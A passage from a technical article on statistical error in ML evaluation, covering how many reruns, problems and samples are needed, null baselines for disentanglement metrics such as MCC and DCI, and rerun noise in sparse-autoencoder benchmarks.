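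Whether the remaining 0.005 belongs in the error bar depends on the claim. Lai, Kwok and colleagues (2018), in *Finite Population Correction for Two-Level Hierarchical Linear Models*, explain that after a complete census the SE is zero if the target is the population covered, but positive if the researcher regards that population as one outcome of a more general process. They warn that researchers could shrink their error bars by arbitrarily redefining the population, and ask them to state and justify the target before the analysis. Korn and Graubard (1998), in *Variance Estimation for Superpopulation Parameters*, argue that scientific interest usually lies in the general process, and that formulas with the correction are then inappropriate. 3D Shapes contains every combination of its factors, so it can reasonably be treated as the whole population if the claim concerns those rendered images.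 It is rarely reasonable to treat a photo collection this way.

Even s/√N can be too small, because it treats the items as independent. Graubard and Korn (2002) show in *Inference for Superpopulation Parameters Using Sample Surveys* that standard formulas can badly understate the uncertainty when the data come in clusters. 3D-Faces, for example, has 127,050 images but only 50 people. With s = 0.5, the simple formula gives an SE of 0.0014. If a fifth of the item variance came from differences between people, those differences alone would contribute √(0.05/50) = 0.032 to the SE for a claim about other faces, and adding more images of the same 50 people would not reduce that contribution.

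When all S models share one pool, part of the pool's effect is common to all their scores. The variance of the method mean then has a third term, σ²_pool, which more seeds or reruns cannot reduce. The common part cancels when the claim is about the difference between two methods that share the pool.

### Reusing 840 images in few-shot learning

*Oops, I Sampled it Again* (Lafargue, Smith and colleagues, 2024) measured what happens when researchers leave out the pool in few-shot learning, where a classifier learns new classes from a handful of labelled examples. A typical evaluation creates 600 small tasks, each with five randomly chosen classes, five training images per class and 15 test images per class. The reported 95% confidence interval is 1.96 times the SD of the 600 task accuracies, divided by √600.

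Each task uses 100 images, so 600 tasks need 60,000. The test set of DTD, a collection of texture photographs, has only 840, so each image appears in about 70 tasks on average. The tasks are independent draws from those 840 images, but far from independent draws from textures in general. Lafargue and colleagues call the usual confidence interval closed because it describes how the result would vary if someone repeated the evaluation on the same data. To compute an open interval, they drew tasks without reusing any image and stopped when the images ran out.

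| Dataset | Images in the test set | Closed interval (± points) | Open interval (± points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTD (textures) | 840 | 0.52 | 4.50 |
| Aircraft | 1,500 | 0.85 | 5.59 |
| Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 13,180 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Traffic Signs | 39,252 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Quickdraw (sketches) | 7,710,295 | 0.66 | 0.36 |

These figures are for one pretrained image model, CLIP, with a logistic regression on top. On the two small datasets, the open interval is seven to nine times as wide. On Quickdraw it is narrower, because 600 tasks use only a small part of the data and the open procedure can create many more.

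The open intervals are probably too wide on small datasets. Without reuse, 840 images are enough for only eight tasks, so the interval also includes noise from how the images happened to be divided among those tasks. Averaging over many overlapping tasks removes that noise without adding new data. For DTD, the right interval for the usual 600-task average should be between ±0.52 and ±4.50.

The choice of interval changed many conclusions. Lafargue and colleagues compared six combinations of model and learning method on nine datasets, which gave 135 pairs. Closed intervals separated 114 pairs and open intervals separated 57. When they gave both members of a pair the same tasks and analysed the differences in accuracy, still without reusing images, the number separated rose from 57 to 94. Hard tasks tend to be hard for both methods, so much of the variation cancels when the accuracies are subtracted.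 In one example the accuracies had a correlation of 0.675, which would make the SE of the difference about 43% smaller than with separate tasks if both methods vary equally.

In one case, on Traffic Signs, the paired test found a significant difference in the opposite direction from the closed intervals. Lafargue and colleagues conclude that a method can be better on a particular dataset but worse on the population behind it, which is doubtful because both procedures drew on the same images. Changing the procedure also changed the accuracies on this dataset. Accuracy for CLIP with logistic regression went from 83.0% to 77.0%, a difference far too large to be explained by either interval. Perhaps classes with few images run out early when sampling is without replacement, so the two procedures average over different mixes of classes. The evidence on the width of the intervals doesn't depend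 on this case.

### The ceiling on repetition

Few-shot researchers ran many tasks but didn't account for the pool the tasks came from. In code evaluation, the question is how much repeated runs help when the calculation includes the pool from the start. For *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 language models write solutions to 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Each model attempted each problem five times with each of two prompts, for 15,840 runs in total, and LeetCode's automatic judge accepted or rejected every program. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next.

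The structure is the same as in the nested model, with problems in the role of seeds. Suppose a model solves a given problem with probability p. Let σ²_b be the variance of p between problems, and let μ_w be the average of p(1 − p), which is the variance of a single pass-or-fail result. For N problems with R runs each,

Var(score) = (σ²_b + μ_w/R) / N

The intraclass correlation, ρ = σ²_b/(σ²_b + μ_w), is the share of single-run variance that comes from differences between problems. Zhou and colleagues define the variance ceiling as the variance with one run divided by the variance with infinitely many:

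ceiling = 1 + μ_w/σ²_b = 1/ρ

They summarised 14 of the models, leaving out two with inconsistent or uncontrollable settings. With the more detailed prompt, the intraclass correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 (median 0.74) and the ceilings from 1.05 to 1.71 (median 1.34). An interval's width depends on the square root of the variance, so even infinitely many runs would narrow the median model's interval by only 14%. For Gemini 3 Flash, the model with the highest ceiling, the formula gives an SE of 3.9 percentage points with one run, 3.2 with five and 3.0 with infinitely many. For Qwen-Turbo, which had the lowest ceiling, the SE falls from 4.8 with one run to 4.7 with infinitely many.

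In the raw results, a model on average either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so there was little variation between runs to average out.

Zhou and colleagues also tested treating the five runs of 99 problems as 495 independent results. For GPT-4.1, the resulting 95% interval was 8.6 points wide, about half the 18.2 points needed for a claim about new problems and about twice the 4.1 points needed for a claim about these 99. In their simulations of three models, intervals computed this way contained the true average over new problems only 60% to 72% of the time. With proper intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard were too close to separate.

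The ceiling applies only to the claim about new problems. For these 99 problems alone, the variance is μ_w/(NR), which more runs can make as small as we like.

The sizes are specific to this benchmark. The models ran at a temperature of 0.3, a fairly low setting for the randomness of their output, and a higher temperature would probably increase μ_w. A benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty would also have a higher ceiling. The 99 problems were the most recent ones, so treating them as a random sample of all problems is an idealisation, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge.

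The calculation also applies to representation metrics. In the training example above, reruns can reduce the variance by at most a factor of 1 + 0.02²/0.08² = 1.06, which narrows the interval for the method mean by at most 3%. In the pool example, the maximum factor is N/n = 10, so reruns can cut the SE by up to about two thirds, from 0.0158 to 0.005.

A comparison can have a much higher ceiling than a single score. Wang studied differences in score between language models answering the same questions. Similar models find the same questions hard, so the variation between questions largely cancels, and rerun noise usually makes up most of what is left. For two training runs scored on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the question part of the SE was about a sixth of the rerun part, which gives a ceiling of about 1 + 6² = 37. On another benchmark, CRUXEval, the question part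 was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and the rerun part was larger at 0.8, but the total SE was nearly the same. Zhou and colleagues measured ceilings only for single scores, so their low values do not show that repetition is useless for comparing two models on shared problems.

### Averaging does not remove bias

For the average of R runs of one model on one pool,

expected squared error = bias² + σ²_metric/R

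and only the second term shrinks.

Suppose the correct score is 0.60, the expected score is 0.63 and the rerun SD is 0.02. A 95% interval based on one run and the known SD contains 0.60 about 68% of the time. With four runs, the interval is half as wide and contains 0.60 about 15% of the time. With 25 runs, it almost never contains 0.60, because averaging reduces the random error but not the 0.03 bias.

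Ten runs on 1,000 points process as many points as one run on 10,000, but if small samples cause a bias proportional to 1/n, the single large run has a tenth of the bias of the ten-run average. Tests on representations with known answers can show how large such biases are for particular metrics. It usually makes sense to raise the metric's internal settings, such as sample size, as far as time allows before deciding how often to rerun it.

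Other biases do not depend on sample size. LeetCode's hidden tests are not exhaustive, so if a model keeps writing the same faulty program and the tests miss the fault, its score is too high in every run. Zhou and colleagues had no additional tests for estimating how often this happens.

Some ways of reducing noise also slightly change the quantity being measured. Wang notes that averaging and fixing the random seed do not change a language model's expected score, but lowering the temperature or taking a majority vote does.

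### Choosing the number of runs

For a claim about one trained model on one pool, the number of reruns follows from the rerun SD and the SE we want:

R = (σ_metric / target SE)²

With σ_metric = 0.02, an SE of 0.01 takes 4 runs and an SE of 0.005 takes 16. The target SE should depend on the size of the gap that matters. If two representations each have an SE of 0.005, their difference has an SE of 0.007, and a true gap of 0.02 has roughly an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% significance level.

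σ_metric is rarely known in advance, so researchers estimate it from a pilot, a small first batch of reruns. With few runs, the estimate is very rough. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the ratio (n − 1) × SD²/σ² for n runs follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which gives a confidence interval for σ, the true SD. The multipliers in the table come from GraphPad, a maker of statistics software. The last two columns apply them to a pilot SD of 0.02.

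| Pilot runs | 95% interval for the true SD, as a multiple of the pilot SD | True SD if the pilot gives 0.02 | Runs needed for an SE of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.29 | 0.010 to 0.126 | 5 to 634 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 | 0.012 to 0.057 | 6 to 132 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 | 0.014 to 0.037 | 8 to 54 |
| 25 | 0.78 to 1.39 | 0.016 to 0.028 | 10 to 31 |

The intervals extend much further above the measured SD than below it, because three or five scores can land close together by luck. In an example from Montana State University, three measurements of bacterial density (7.13, 7.40 and 7.21 on a log scale) have an SD of 0.139, with a 95% interval from 0.072 to 0.872. A small SD from three runs is therefore weak evidence that a metric is stable, although a large one is enough to show that it is noisy. For scores that are close to 0 or 1, or that take only a few values, the normal distribution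 fits badly and the table is only a rough guide.

If a rerun takes seconds, a pilot of 10 to 25 runs is simplest. If it takes hours, one can combine small pilots. Ten similar representations with three runs each provide 20 degrees of freedom. If the true rerun SD is about the same for all ten, the square root of their average variance has a 95% interval of 0.77 to 1.44 times the estimate. One can also recalculate the SE as results come in and add runs until it reaches the target. The stopping rule should depend on the SE alone, because stopping as soon as a gap looks significant produces too many false findings.

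Results for individual items can make the estimate of rerun variance precise even in a small pilot. Wang gives an example with 100 questions, five runs and a 50% chance of a correct answer each time. One could estimate the rerun variance from the five total scores, or by measuring the variance within each question and averaging over the questions. The first estimate is about 500 times as variable as the second. The uncertainty in the SD is about 35% with the first method and less than 2% with the second. The second method requires fresh, independent draws for every question. It would miss noise that affects all the items in a run together, such as noise from refitting the classifier in Z-diff, which only full reruns capture.

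Planning is harder when a claim involves more than one source of variation. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains how to plan for language models that grade written answers, using generalizability theory, a framework from psychological testing. The first step is to estimate the variance components from a pilot, and the second is to project the precision for other numbers of prompts, models and runs. A prompt's effects are consistent across runs, so averaging more runs does not remove them, and the projection must count prompts separately.

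The projected number of runs is only as reliable as the pilot data behind it. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) applies the theory to the brands that language models recommend, and calculates how many repeated queries would reliably separate the average answers to different prompts. For five prompts to Google's Gemini, the best estimate was 56 runs, but the interval started at 19 and had no finite upper limit. In 35% of the resampled datasets, the prompts showed no real difference, so no number of runs could have separated them.

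In Zhou and colleagues' data, estimates of the ceiling from pilots of two or three runs on half the problems had a typical error of 0.18 to 0.27. That error is large compared with 0.34, the median amount by which the ceiling exceeded 1, but small enough to distinguish a ceiling near 1 from one of 5 or 10. They recommend such a pilot to find out whether further repetition is worthwhile, and would spend the rest of the budget on new problems.

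For a claim about a training method, the choice is between more reruns and more models, and cost enters as well. Krzywinski, Altman and Blainey (2014), in *Nested designs*, give the best number of repeats at each level of a nested experiment. In the notation used here, if training a model costs c_train and one metric run costs c_metric,

best R = √[(c_train / c_metric) × (σ²_metric / σ²_train)]

With σ_train = 0.08, σ_metric = 0.02 and training using 100 times as much compute as scoring, the best number of scoring runs per model is R = 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. The exact choice matters little, because for the same total compute the variance is only 2% higher with one run per model than with three, and 5% higher with ten. Two or three runs per model are a sensible default in this case, since they also allow the two variances to be estimated separately. If training used 10,000 times as much compute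 as scoring, the best R would be 25.

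## Tests on constructed representations with known answers

Reruns cannot show whether a metric's average is right, because nobody knows the correct score of a trained model. Carbonneau and colleagues trained one kind of variational autoencoder with 36 combinations of settings on two image datasets and ranked the results with each metric. Most pairs of rankings agreed only weakly, and some partly reversed each other, but the researchers could not tell from the scores which ranking was right.

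For their other experiments they therefore replaced the trained model with a formula. A program draws factor values at random and computes the code directly from them, so there are no images, training or training seed. The formula fixes how modular, compact and explicit the code is, so the right score is known, at least for the extreme cases. Sepliarskaia and colleagues had earlier checked whether each metric scores every disentangled representation high and every entangled one low, and found counterexamples. Constructed codes also show how scores behave between the extremes and with limited data.

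### From a perfect code to pure noise

The first experiment was the one that exposed the bias of Z-max Variance. Its code blended eight factors with random noise:

code = (1 − α) × factors + α × noise

The factors and the noise were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and α rose from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Each of the 100 seeds had its own 20,000 data points, which were used for every metric. The correct score is 1 at α = 0, where each code dimension copies one factor, and 0 at α = 1, where the code is pure noise.

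Most metrics came close to the known answers at both ends of the scale. The exceptions were Z-max Variance and the explicitness score, discussed earlier, and the Interventional Robustness Score, which fell short of a perfect score because it treats all points in a bin as having the same factor value. With ten bins, each 0.1 wide, a point can lie up to 0.05 from its bin's average, while the largest distance from the overall average is 0.5. The score is then about 1 − 0.05/0.5 = 0.9, and more data will not raise it unless the bins also become narrower.

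DCI with lasso scored pure noise at more than 0.3 for both disentanglement and completeness. Its formulas for these scores convert importances into shares, so only their relative sizes matter. If the penalty leaves a factor with only one nonzero weight, even one as small as 0.002, the dimension with that weight gets a share of 1 and the factor gets a completeness of 1. Larger samples shrink such weights but not necessarily their shares. Even without a penalty, eight random weights would give a score of a little over 0.1 at any sample size. Readers can detect the problem from the third DCI score, informativeness, which stays near 0 for noise.

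A second experiment mixed the factors without adding noise. Each code dimension combined one factor, with weight 1 − α, and its neighbour, with weight α. At α = 0.5 every dimension depends equally on two factors, yet Z-diff returned a perfect score. Fixing a factor reduces the variation in the two dimensions it feeds, and no other factor feeds the same pair, so the linear classifier can always identify the fixed factor and a hundred reruns would all give a score of 1.0.

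### The error at a given sample size

To find out how much data each metric needs, Carbonneau and colleagues generated 100,000 data points and multiplied the factors by a random mixing matrix, in which each entry had a 75% chance of being zero. They scored the first 100, 1,000 and 10,000 points, and took the absolute difference between each score and the score on all 100,000. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the differences.

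Most metrics gave a reasonable estimate from 1,000 points, but DCI with a random forest and Z-min Variance were still typically off by about 0.03 at 10,000. With errors of that size, two equally good representations, each scored on its own 10,000 points, would differ by about 0.04 on average. The 0.03 includes the effect of which points were sampled, any bias from the smaller sample and, presumably, the random draws within the two runs being compared. Rerunning a metric on the same points shows only the variation from those random draws.

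Z-max Variance needed far more data because it has to fill the ten million combinations of fixed factors described in the first section. With 100,000 points, only about 1% share a combination with another point, and averaging 100 points per combination would take a billion. Z-min Variance fixes only one factor, so 10,000 points put about 1,000 in each bin.

Coarser bins help with the shortage, since three bins per factor leave 2,187 combinations with about 46 points in each. But the "fixed" factors then vary over a third of their range, which Carbonneau and colleagues warn can push scores too high. The reference score for this metric is also doubtful, because 100,000 points are too few to give the right answer.

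### Why pure noise can score well

*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) extended the design to correlated factors, codes with many more dimensions than factors, and much smaller samples. Its default was five factors, 1,000 samples and five seeds. It focused mostly on the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which 25 of the 62 papers in its literature review used, while two used DCI.

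The MCC starts from the correlation between every factor and every code dimension. It then matches each factor with a different dimension, choosing the matching with the largest total:

MCC = average over factors of |correlation between the factor and its matched dimension|

MCC-P uses ordinary (Pearson) correlations, and MCC-S uses rank correlations. If the four combinations of colour and size are equally common, representation A from the first section has an MCC of 1. In the entangled representation B, each dimension correlates at ±0.71 with each factor, so the MCC is 0.71.

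To find the score of an uninformative code, Joshi and colleagues used a null encoder, which outputs random numbers unrelated to the factors. The right score is 0, but the matching step looks for the largest correlations, and some are large by luck. The size of the effect follows in three steps:

1. In a sample of n points, the correlation between two unrelated variables is roughly normal, with mean 0 and SD 1/√n.
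2. Each factor can choose among m dimensions. The chance that a normal variable lies more than t SDs above its mean is roughly e^(−t²/2), so about m × e^(−t²/2) of the m correlations exceed t SDs. This number falls to 1 at t = √(2 log m), where log is the natural logarithm. The largest correlation is therefore around √(2 log m) × 1/√n = √(2 log m / n).
3. The MCC averages such maxima over the factors. They all have about the same size, so the average does too, as long as there are many more dimensions than factors.

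Joshi and colleagues compared this approximation with the MCC-P they observed for noise with as many dimensions as factors. The formula's values in their comparison correspond to m = 10.

| m/n | n if m = 10 | √(2 log m / n) | Observed MCC-P for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.21 | about 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 0.30 | about 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.48 | about 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 0.68 | about 0.95 |

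A score of 0.83 for pure noise is higher than the 0.71 of representation B, which contains all the information about both factors.

They conclude that the ratio m/n governs the inflation and that MCC is unreliable when the ratio exceeds about 0.1, but their formula does not support this as a general rule. At a ratio of 0.5, it gives 0.48 for 10 dimensions and 20 samples, 0.21 for 100 and 200, and 0.08 for 1,000 and 2,000. For a language model with 4,096 dimensions and 400 samples, the ratio is about 10, but the formula gives 0.20, which is too large to ignore but far below 0.95.

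The observed scores are also surprisingly high. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to the roughness of the approximation and to heavy tails in small samples. But for 20 points of normal data, the exact distribution gives a correlation of only about 0.42 for the best of ten unrelated dimensions. Perhaps the program computed the correlations on a held-out fifth of the data, or four points, though the paper describes such a split only for metrics that train a predictor. With four points, an absolute correlation is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the best matching of ten factors to ten dimensions averages about 0.85. In any case, the 0.83 probably reflects tiny samples more than the ratio.

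Noise did not inflate every metric. The R² of a trained predictor stayed near 0 at every size tested, because chance correlations in the training data do not carry over to the test data. DCI's disentanglement score rose moderately in small samples and was close to 0 in large ones. This seems to conflict with Carbonneau and colleagues, who found a score above 0.3 with 20,000 points and eight dimensions, where m/n is only 0.0004. The strength of the lasso penalty may explain the difference, since a weak penalty leaves a few of the weights for a noise code that a strong one would remove.

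### Errors that remain with unlimited data

The MCC is inflated for noise because the sample is finite, and the inflation disappears as n grows. Joshi and colleagues distinguish this effect from misspecification, where the metric's assumptions do not fit the data or the code. Misspecification gives the wrong score even with infinitely many samples.

Their main example is correlation between the factors. Suppose one code dimension holds colour plus half of size, and the other holds size plus half of colour, with both factors scaled to an SD of 1. If the correlation between colour and size is ρ, each dimension's correlation with its main factor is

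(1 + 0.5ρ) / √(1.25 + ρ)

With independent factors, this gives an MCC of 0.89. If most large objects in the dataset are blue, so that ρ = 0.9, the MCC rises to 0.99. The code mixes the factors as before, but size and colour are now so strongly correlated that mixing them hardly lowers the code's correlations with the factors. The formula uses the true correlations, so a larger sample would only bring the estimated MCC closer to 0.99. In the experiments, entangled codes reached an MCC of 0.97 in this way.

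The MCC also ignores missing factors when the code has fewer dimensions than there are factors. It averages only over the matched pairs, so a code that copied only one of ten independent factors still scored 1.0.

The spread of the scores does not reflect any of this. When Joshi and colleagues compared the metrics across sample sizes, the correlation-based scores had SDs below 0.01. The largest SD, about 0.35, was for R² on nonlinear codes with 50 samples. Yet noise and correlated factors distorted R² least, so choosing a metric for its small SD would have favoured the MCC instead.

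### Null baselines

The MCC uses no random numbers, so rerunning it on the same data and codes gives an SD of 0. If each run instead drew new data and a new pure-noise code, with 4,096 dimensions, 400 samples and five factors, the MCC would average about 0.19 with an SD of only about 0.007. In a results table, 0.19 ± 0.007 looks like a weak but precisely measured signal. Readers can recognise it as noise only if the table also gives the null baseline, the score of an uninformative code under the same conditions.

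Joshi and colleagues recommend computing every metric on a random or constant code with the same numbers of samples, dimensions and factors. For some metrics, the expected score can be derived from theory. A Z-diff or Z-min Variance classifier that guesses among eight factors is right 1/8 of the time, so its null baseline is 0.125.

Shuffling is often better than generating noise. One keeps the trained model's codes but gives each data point the factor values of another, randomly chosen point. This breaks the link between codes and factors but preserves everything else about the codes, including correlations between dimensions, which reduce the number of independent chances for a lucky match. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used this method for scores that measure how similar two models' representations are. They shuffled the pairing of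 inputs 200 times, took roughly the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores as a threshold τ, and rescaled the observed score s:

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

With τ = 0.20, a raw score of 0.45 becomes 0.31 and a perfect score stays at 1. Subtracting the baseline without rescaling would reduce a perfect score to 0.80, although chance contributes almost nothing to a perfect correlation.

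The shuffled runs must repeat every selection step. Researchers who compare two models often report the best score over all pairs of layers, and the maximum over M pairs exceeds a typical null score by up to an amount proportional to √log M. Gröger and colleagues therefore took the same maximum in every shuffled run. On real vision and language models, the correlation between linear CKA (a widely used similarity score) and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the correlation for a score based on shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues caution that clustered data, such as many photos of the same person, need restricted shuffles that keep the clusters together.

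A different remedy is to prevent most of the inflation by choosing the best-correlated dimension for each factor on one part of the data and measuring its correlation on another. A dimension that correlated best by chance has no advantage on new data, so a noise dimension's absolute correlation on n new points would typically be about 0.8/√n, however many candidates there were. With 1,000 new points, this is 0.025.

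Untrained networks are another common baseline. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025), for example, compared the MCC of trained sparse autoencoders with that of a randomly initialised one. A network with random weights still passes on information about its input. In *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, simple classifiers reached 84% accuracy from the internal activity of a randomly initialised language model, against 94% for the trained one. Beating an untrained network therefore shows that training added something, which is a stronger result than beating noise.

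In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder when comparing autoencoders of different sizes. They do this because a larger autoencoder has more candidate features for each human-labelled concept, which improves the best match even without training.

Some popular metrics give baselines of this kind nearly the same scores as trained models. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on random language models can get interpretability scores close to those from trained models. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for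 fully trained ones, and 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of whether a few features can predict a concept. A small SD would make these gaps of 0.03 statistically significant, but they would still be small.

### Plotting the score against sample size

A null baseline shows what the metric gives when there is nothing to find, but not how much the score of an informative code depends on the amount of data. To measure this, one can apply the design of Carbonneau and colleagues to a trained model. With 10,000 labelled points, for example, one would score several random subsets of 1,250, 2,500 and 5,000 points, then the full set, keeping all other settings fixed, and plot the mean and SD at each size.

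The last step of the curve, from n/2 to n samples, gives a rough estimate of the bias remaining at n. If the bias is proportional to 1/n, doubling the sample halves it, so the remaining bias equals the change over that step. If it is proportional to 1/√n, as for the MCC of noise, the remaining bias is about 2.4 times the change. With 64 dimensions, the formula for noise gives an MCC of 0.18 at 250 samples and 0.13 at 500. The change is 0.053, so the estimated bias is 0.13, which is the whole score, as it should be for noise.

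On Joshi and colleagues' constructed codes, the MCC mostly settled by 100 samples, while DCI and R² needed about 500. A score that stays stable as samples are added rules out only errors that depend on sample size. For example, the mixed code with correlated factors would have a stable score of 0.99.

A mean and SD for a trained model are much easier to interpret next to a null baseline and a sample-size curve. All three can be computed without knowing the right answer, but none of them detects misspecification. Detecting it requires a constructed code that resembles the case at hand, with similar correlations between the factors and the same number of dimensions.

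### What constructed codes leave open

Constructed representations never fully resemble trained ones. Carbonneau and colleagues drew independent, evenly spread factors and mostly combined them linearly. Joshi and colleagues added correlated factors and several nonlinear codes, but they note that their work does not cover discrete factors, such as object shape, or encoders with random output. They leave a systematic study of trained encoders to future work. A trained model may have unused dimensions, or encode a factor well for some images and badly for others.

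The sizes of the errors are therefore hard to transfer to trained models. The error of 0.03 at 10,000 points is an average over one family of random mixing matrices, and a particular trained model could have a larger or smaller error. Rerun noise is also hard to transfer. On a perfect constructed code, Z-min Variance gets almost every vote right and has an SD of almost 0, but on a trained model where it gets 80% of votes right, it has the binomial noise calculated earlier.

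A metric's failures on constructed representations are a better guide to its behavior on trained models than its successes are. If a metric gives a high score to a simple mixture or to noise, a high score on a trained model is weak evidence of disentanglement. A metric that passes these tests may still fail on codes that nobody thought to construct.

Constructed codes also can't show how much a method's results vary between training seeds, because they involve no training. Korznikov and colleagues came closer to practice by training real autoencoders on synthetic data with known features. The right answer is still known in this design, but a low score can result from either poor training or a poor metric.

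## Repeated scoring of fixed sparse autoencoders

Constructed codes reveal a metric's biases, but its rerun noise has to be measured on trained representations. The most detailed recent data come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Chanin changed only the random seed of each benchmark and found that one SAE's average interpretability score had an SD of 0.004. Van der Ben and colleagues changed details of the scoring procedure and found that the score of a single feature could move across most of its range. The results are compatible because Chanin's SD is for an average over 1,000 features.

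### SAEs and their benchmarks

At each token (a word or part of a word), a language model holds its intermediate results in a list of numbers, the activation vector x. An SAE rewrites x as a much longer list h, in which most entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild x from h:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

The first line is the encoder, where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0, and the second is the decoder. In the basic design, training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to minimise

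‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of h)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity, with λ setting the balance between them. The list h is the code, and each of its entries is a code dimension, usually called a feature. For the language model Gemma-2-2B, x has 2,304 entries, and one widely used SAE turns them into a code with about 16,000 entries, of which about 125 are active at a time.

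Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable concept. Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses, so *SAEBench* scores SAEs in eight indirect ways:

- Loss recovered measures how well the language model still predicts text when x̂ replaces x.
- Sparse probing measures how accurately a classifier detects a concept, such as a text's language, from the k most relevant features.
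- Automated interpretability (autointerp) tests whether a language model can tell from a written description of a feature which texts activate it.
- RAVEL tests whether swapping features can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language spoken there.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) measures how well deleting N features removes an unwanted cue, such as gender, from a classifier of professions.
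- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether deleting the N features most relevant to one class harms the classifier for that class and no other.
- Feature absorption measures how often a general feature ("starts with S") stays silent because a more specific one has taken its place.
- Unlearning tests whether suppressing features removes dangerous biological knowledge and leaves other knowledge intact.

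*SAEBench* lists "deterministic and reproducible" metrics among its requirements but acknowledges that some of its results are noisy. Fixing the seed meets this requirement, but it only hides the variation that would appear across reruns with different seeds.

### Five runs on the same SAE

Chanin ran six benchmarks five times each on a Gemma-2-2B SAE with about 65,000 features. Each run used a new seed and stored no intermediate results, so that the runs were independent. One of the six benchmarks was sae-probes, a later version of sparse probing with 113 classification tasks instead of 35. The table shows some of the results. The coefficient of variation (CV) is the SD divided by the mean. The next section derives the last column.

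| Benchmark | Mean | SD | CV | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |
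| TPP, N = 500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 2.8% | 0.039 |

Across all 25 scores, the SDs range from 0.001 to 0.022. The CVs differ far more, partly because some of the means are close to zero. TPP has an SD of 0.010 with either 10 or 500 deleted features, but its CV is 39% with 10 and 2.8% with 500. With 10 deleted features, the mean is only 0.025, smaller than the minimum reliable difference of about 0.04.

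An average score can also have a small SD when its parts have large ones. RAVEL's main score, disentanglement, had an SD of only 0.001, but it averages one score for changing the intended fact and another for leaving other facts alone, which had SDs of 0.019 and 0.018. Their errors must have cancelled almost completely. A likely reason is that RAVEL trains a mask to choose which features to swap. A mask that swaps more features changes the intended fact more often but also disturbs more of the others. Anyone who reports either part separately needs that part's larger SD.

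The extra tasks in sae-probes explain only some of its stability. If the errors on different tasks were independent, going from 35 tasks to 113 would reduce the SD by a factor of √(113/35) = 1.8. Chanin repeated the experiment on three more SAEs, two of them for other language models. With k = 1, the SD of sae-probes was four to nine times smaller than that of sparse probing on three of the four SAEs, and about equal on the fourth. sae-probes also sets the strength of its classifiers' penalty by cross-validation, which probably reduces the SD.

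### The minimum reliable difference

Suppose we score two SAEs once each and find a gap. The minimum reliable difference is the smallest gap that rerun noise alone would rarely produce, where "rarely" here means in 5% of comparisons. Chanin derives it as follows:

1. If both scores have the same rerun SD, σ, and are independent, their difference has a variance of 2σ² and an SD of σ√2.
2. If we knew σ, the threshold would be 1.96 × σ√2 = 2.77σ.
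3. We have only an estimate s from five runs, so the normal value 1.96 gives way to the larger value from Student's t distribution with 5 − 1 = 4 degrees of freedom, which is 2.776.

minimum reliable difference = t(0.025, 4) × s√2 ≈ 3.93s

For sae-probes with k = 5, s is 0.002 and the threshold is 0.008, so a gap of 0.005 between two SAEs is not reliable. The threshold only limits false alarms. If the true gap is exactly 0.008, scoring each SAE once will produce a gap below the threshold about half the time.

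The derivation assumes that scores are equally noisy for the two SAEs being compared and the SAE used to estimate s. If the second SAE has twice the SD of the first and s comes from the first, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 15%. Chanin reports that the SD varies by up to about twofold across the four SAEs and recommends recomputing the threshold for a specific SAE when precision matters. The full results show larger differences for some scores. For SCR with N = 500, the SD was 0.007 on an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.060 on one for GPT-2 small. This ratio of more than eight is too large to be explained by having only five runs, so a threshold computed for that score on one SAE can't be relied on for another.

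With S runs of each SAE, the variance of each mean falls to σ²/S, and the threshold becomes

t(0.025, 2S − 2) × s√(2/S)

| Runs per SAE | Multiplier from the formula | Multiplier as published | Threshold for SCR, N = 10 (s = 0.008) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (with s from five earlier runs) | 3.93 | 3.93 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 2.27 | 1.6 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 1.46 | 1.0 | 0.012 |

The published multipliers for three and five runs omit the formula's factor of √2, which accounts for the noise in the second SAE. Using them would produce false alarms in about 12% of comparisons with three runs and 15% with five.

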